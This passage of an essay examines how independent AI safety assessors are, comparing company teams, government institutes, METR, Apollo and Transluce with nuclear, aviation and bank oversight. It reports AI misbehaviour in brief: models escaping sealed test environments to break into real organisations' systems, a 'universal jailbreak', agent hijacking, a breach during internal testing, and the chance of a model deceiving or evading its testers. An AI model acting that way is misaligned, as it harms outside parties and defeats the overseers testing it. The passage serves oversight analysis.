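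The second objection is speed, which OpenAI gave as part of the reason for its merger. In a memo quoted by WIRED, Chen told staff that the company was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shortened. A separate office offers no protection if its findings arrive after the launch. However, haste also damages assessments by a company's own teams. In 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its required full assessments from three months to six because the shorter interval had led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones.

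In the Hugging Face case, separating assessment from operations need not have slowed the response. A safety officer sitting next to the testers could have stopped the evaluation within minutes on 27 June, if the officer did not report to the person waiting for the results. Working beside the testers gives the officer fast access to the evidence, and a separate chain of command makes it easier to act on that evidence.

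Changing who assessors report to does much less about their financial incentives. Many employees of AI developers, including people who assess risk, own shares in the company. Suppose a tester owns shares worth $2 million and delaying a model would lower their price by 5%. A finding that delayed the model would cost her $100,000, whichever manager she reported to. The Gujarat auditors made up readings for much less money. Owning shares can also encourage caution, because a public disaster would lower their price, but much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares.

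Under Anthropic's policy, an outside organisation that reviews its Risk Reports may not have a financial interest in the company. The same rule applies to the individual reviewers and anyone above them in their reporting chain, but not to the experts who draft the reports or the two officials who approve them. Applying it to everyone would be impractical because the company pays skilled researchers partly in shares. The company could still pay a small group of assessors entirely in cash and promise that their pay would not depend on a launch.

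A shared outlook is harder to change than a pay scheme. People often join a safety-minded developer because they believe the world is better off if careful companies build the most powerful models. The belief may be correct, and Anthropic argues for it at the start of its policy. But it can also make test results showing that a model is dangerous seem less decisive, because a less careful competitor might soon release something similar. The Israeli conception similarly made it easy to discount Syrian tanks.

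Google DeepMind also considers what other companies' models can do when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. Separate estimators inside either company would probably share much of this outlook, since they would come from the same small group of specialists. It would help to write down what evidence would change the conclusion, as Shlaim advised analysts to do with their assumptions. Anthropic has partly done this by naming the situations in which it would delay a model, but it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is in one of them, because that depends on how far its competitors have got.

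## Regulators, government institutes and outside auditors of AI

Outside assessors need not own shares in an AI developer or report to a manager who wants a model released. They still depend on the developer for access to the model, its records and the staff who can explain them, and they may also depend on it for their fees and permission to publish. Their own employers may want the AI industry to grow. The main outside assessors differ on all these points.

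| Assessor | Who decides that it will assess a model | Who pays | What it sees | May it publish? | Does its parent body promote AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute and the developer, by agreement | Government | What the developer agrees to share | Yes, apart from sensitive details | Yes, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The centre and the developer, by agreement | Government | What the developer agrees to share | Yes, apart from sensitive details | Yes, the Department of Commerce |
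| EU AI Office | The office, under the AI Act | EU budget | Documents and models that it can demand by law | Yes, but it must protect trade secrets | Yes, the European Commission |
| METR | The developer, by inviting it | Mostly donors | Depends on the agreement | Yes, after the developer's redactions | It has no parent body |
| Commercial auditors | The developer | The developer | Whatever the contract allows | Often only with the developer's consent | Some belong to firms that sell AI services |

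Taxpayers fund the British and American institutes, so neither loses a fee by displeasing a company. But a company can decline to give them a model. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's agreements with both as voluntary. It also reports that the American institute got early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web, and found two security flaws. The institute's staff at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but when they combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI had good reason to cooperate because it wanted to find such flaws and could fix them, but it would have less reason to welcome a test that might stop a launch.

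METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in 2022, partly because she thought a neutral third party should develop safety tests, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning for METR's first Frontier Risk Report. The companies chose which non-public evidence METR could disclose but could not edit its conclusions. METR has no product to sell, but its staff come from the same small field as the developers' own safety teams and may share their assumptions.

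### When one agency promotes and regulates

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gave a single US agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, the job of both encouraging private companies to build nuclear power stations and protecting the public from the dangers of those stations. By the early 1970s, critics doubted that the commission could do both. One dispute concerned the emergency systems meant to cool a reactor that had lost its water. Public hearings that began in 1972 revealed that experts in the commission's own laboratories doubted whether these systems would work.

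The regulators inside the commission also had trouble getting the research they wanted. The division that developed new reactors controlled the money for safety studies, and its head, Milton Shaw, cared more about the next generation of reactors than about further checks on existing ones. The regulators therefore depended on that division for research, much as the imaginary civilian office depended on the army's summaries.

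In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission. It gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to a separate agency. The new regulator got its own research office, which was probably as important as its new name and chain of command. But most of its staff came from the old commission. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential inquiry found signs that the old commission's promotional outlook still influenced how the new one regulated.

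The regulator had also been slow to respond to a warning from one of its inspectors. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut off emergency cooling water. The inspector, James Creswell, spent months trying to interest his superiors in problems at the plant. He met two of the commissioners six days before operators at Three Mile Island made much the same mistake. By then none of his superiors had a duty to promote nuclear power, so the delay had some other cause.

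The British, American and European bodies in the table all belong to parent organisations that have both of the old commission's tasks. The department that houses the UK institute also wants businesses and public services to use more AI, and the US Department of Commerce exists to help American industry. The same minister may hear one day that a model is dangerous and the next that its developer plans to build a data centre in the country, though this does not mean that ministers edit test results.

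### Boeing's own inspectors

The opposite arrangement leaves assessment with the people who know the product best. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long let manufacturers' employees do part of this work for it, because it could not afford enough engineers to check everything itself. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, many of the people who confirmed for the FAA that the aircraft met its rules were paid and managed by Boeing.

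The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down based on data from a single sensor. The software contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people. A committee of the House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake in a simulator in 2012. Boeing judged that such a delay could be catastrophic in a real aircraft. Several of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about the result, but the committee found no evidence that any of them had told the agency.

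In this case the contrary data reached people who had the expertise to understand it and the formal authority to raise it. Their chain of command is one plausible reason it went no further. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they had felt undue pressure. The FAA's own engineers were more independent, but some did not know how powerful Boeing had made the software during development, so had no reason to ask about it.

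Congress kept delegation after the crashes. A law of December 2020 gave the FAA more say over which of the manufacturers' employees could act for it and banned manufacturers from interfering with them. To abolish delegation, the agency would have had to hire a very large number of specialists away from the industry. AI regulators have the same difficulty, and they also have to match higher salaries and keep up with a product that changes every few months.

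### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act has the strongest current rules on access to AI models. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them and reduce serious risks. The EU AI Office can evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's documents do not show whether it complies or if the office suspects a serious risk. It can require access to the model, including its source code. The European Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, and it can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

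The Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Signatories promise to test their riskiest models themselves and to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate them too. The two main exceptions let a developer skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has searched early and found no suitable evaluator. The second exception allows for a real shortage of evaluators, but the developer runs the search and also chooses the evaluator if it finds one.

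American states have focused more on disclosure and on the auditors themselves. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to an office in the state's financial regulator. Developers must also explain how they use outside assessors, but they don't have to hire any. An audit requirement like the one in Illinois's SB 315 goes further, but, as in Gujarat, its value will probably depend on who picks and pays the auditor and whether anyone rechecks the results.

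Two California bills introduced in 2025 proposed state oversight of AI auditors. AB 1405 proposed a state register of auditors and a way for the public to report their misconduct. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify developers' safety, and its early version gave certified developers some protection in lawsuits. State approval might keep out incompetent auditors. But if several approved bodies compete for a developer's business, the most lenient may win it, and legal protection would give developers more reason to seek a lenient certificate.

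The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) notes that it was still unclear who would fund the evaluators, what access they would have and to whom they would report.

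### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, with "employee-like access". Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic compared the idea with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside a large bank because the bank knows its own risks better than any outsider.

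Anthropic first named a commercial evaluator, Faculty, the consulting firm Accenture's specialist AI business. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Accenture could lose far more than its audit fee if its team embarrassed Anthropic.

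The evaluators and the companies then negotiated over publication. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

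Anthropic's terms for METR, announced on 15 October, are much closer to the original promise. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly disagree with a redaction without revealing the contents. The team does not share its work with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

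Most evaluators will get less access than METR, which is on the highest of Anthropic's three levels. Evaluators on the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. They include SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things an evaluator needs. It defines independence as holding no shares in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally, and Accenture would have difficulty meeting the financial part.

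### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI published its own principles in September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that they included time for the company to fix problems before assessors published them. This delay is normal for security flaws, which criminals could otherwise exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding about how the company makes decisions.

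On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, all of them specialist research organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to evade control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with OpenAI approving which employees they can speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run at first, and a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
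| Transluce | How good OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour are | Six weeks, and no published results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more employees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like".

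Requiring approval for interviews could greatly affect what assessors learn. Suppose that five of 200 relevant employees know about a worrying result. If the assessors interview 20 people chosen at random, they have about a 41% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If a manager chooses the 20, the chance could be anywhere from zero to 100%, and the assessors could not know which. A manager who thinks the result is unimportant could leave out all five without intending to hide anything.

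Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work in public an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee says unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This rule keeps office rumours out of published findings. It also means that a junior employee's doubts need the company's confirmation, much as Siman-Tov's doubts needed Gedaliah's confirmation in 1973. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

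Transluce has a similar right. It will accept no payment from OpenAI, though the company provides computing power and equipment. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and has a legitimate interest in checking for security risks and conflicts of interest. But this pilot lets the company being assessed control the outside assessor's staff, whereas after the 737 MAX crashes Congress gave the regulator more control over which of the manufacturer's staff could assess an aircraft.

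The restriction on internal models is the more serious weakness, because the Hugging Face breach took place in an internal test. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its testers, the public would not learn of it from Transluce. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, whose members can act on it. The committee is therefore the only reader outside the company's management guaranteed to see the most important evidence.

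Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of what outsiders examine. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi agrees that the pilots fall well short of Altman's promise but considers them useful and the assessors credible. Each is right in part, because Transluce may well discover that some of OpenAI's tests are poor, but none of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

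Assessors also depend on employees who are willing to talk, because they cannot ask about problems that nobody dares to mention. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI disputed their account, and the public evidence does not settle who is right, but Balesni reported that former colleagues were afraid to speak.

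Lawsuits are another way to get information from AI companies. In November California sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general described the breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI can contest these allegations. But a state that sues a company can ask a judge to order it to hand over documents, which none of the four assessors can do.

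### Findings the companies did not want

Outside assessors have published conclusions that the companies they assessed would not have chosen. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its model. METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately.

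The next review concerned Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which can be crossed if progress reaches twice its normal pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises a longer study that appeared on the same day, 5 November. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence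 interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

Those figures are close to the threshold, but they depend heavily on the models and method used. When METR included other developers' models in the calculation, the increase fell to 1.4 times, and different methods gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier models scored too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Still, an outside assessor had put a number and a range on a judgement that Anthropic's policy leaves to two of its own officials.

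Readers cannot fully check the number. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could share its main conclusions freely. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up could help others go faster. This is a good reason here, because the danger METR was measuring is speed itself. But it also means that the more informative the evidence is, the stronger the case for hiding it. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's work without publishing the secrets, as the engineering colleges did for the auditors in Gujarat.

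Government testers have run into a different limit, a lack of access. Before OpenAI released its GPT-5.5 model in 2026, experts at the UK institute found a "universal jailbreak" in six hours. This is a way past the model's safeguards that works for a whole range of forbidden requests. OpenAI said that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final version. Although the institute was independent enough to publish the flaw, it could not establish whether the fix had worked.

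### When the developer stops the test

Access that depends on a developer's agreement can also end. In April 2026, three of Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that Anthropic had contracted the tests to an outside firm, Irregular. The models had reached the open internet from test environments meant to be sealed. Anthropic disclosed the break-ins on 30 July and halted external cybersecurity evaluations. On 31 August it announced that it had resumed them with new controls (Captain Compliance, *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*, 2026).

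Halting the tests was sensible because another one might have damaged another organisation. But during the halt, outsiders could not measure one of the most dangerous abilities of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic decided when testing would resume. A company with a worse motive could give the same reason for a halt. The EU AI Office could in principle have insisted on a safe test during those weeks, while the British and American institutes could only have asked for one.

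The incident also weakens any simple case for outside testers. Irregular was a separate company, but the tests still reached real systems. An independent assessor has less reason to excuse a bad result, but independence does not make the test environment more secure.

### How much access is enough?

METR's two recent investigations, of OpenAI and Anthropic, show how much time and access can matter. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit spent two days at OpenAI, which later invited them back for a total of six. Together they had at most 18 working days, compared with nearly 140 for the Anthropic study. They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A fully independent team with six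 days may therefore miss more than a less independent one with three months.

Spending more time inside a company can lead evaluators to adopt its view of risk. This has sometimes happened to bank examiners, Anthropic's model for embedded evaluators. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed the dangers that led to the financial crisis. He found that they deferred too much to the banks and were reluctant to speak up. The banks did not pay their salaries, but the supervisors had worked beside the bankers for years, depended on them for information and gradually accepted their view of what was normal.

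The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's partial answer was to station resident inspectors at power plants, a programme it began in the late 1970s and extended after Three Mile Island. The inspectors work at their plant every day and can go almost anywhere in it, but they report to the commission, which normally moves them to another site within seven years. Plants pay for the inspections through fees, but they cannot choose their inspectors or withhold the fees because they dislike a report.

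METR's team at Anthropic works on site, as a resident inspector does, and has much of the same access. No law requires the arrangement, so Anthropic could decline to renew it. The team's task is also harder than that of an inspector, who can compare a valve with its specification. NPR quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research as saying it is very difficult to ensure that test results reveal much about a model outside the settings where it was tested. For the next few years, the people best able to reduce this problem will probably be the models' developers and the few outsiders to whom they give access.
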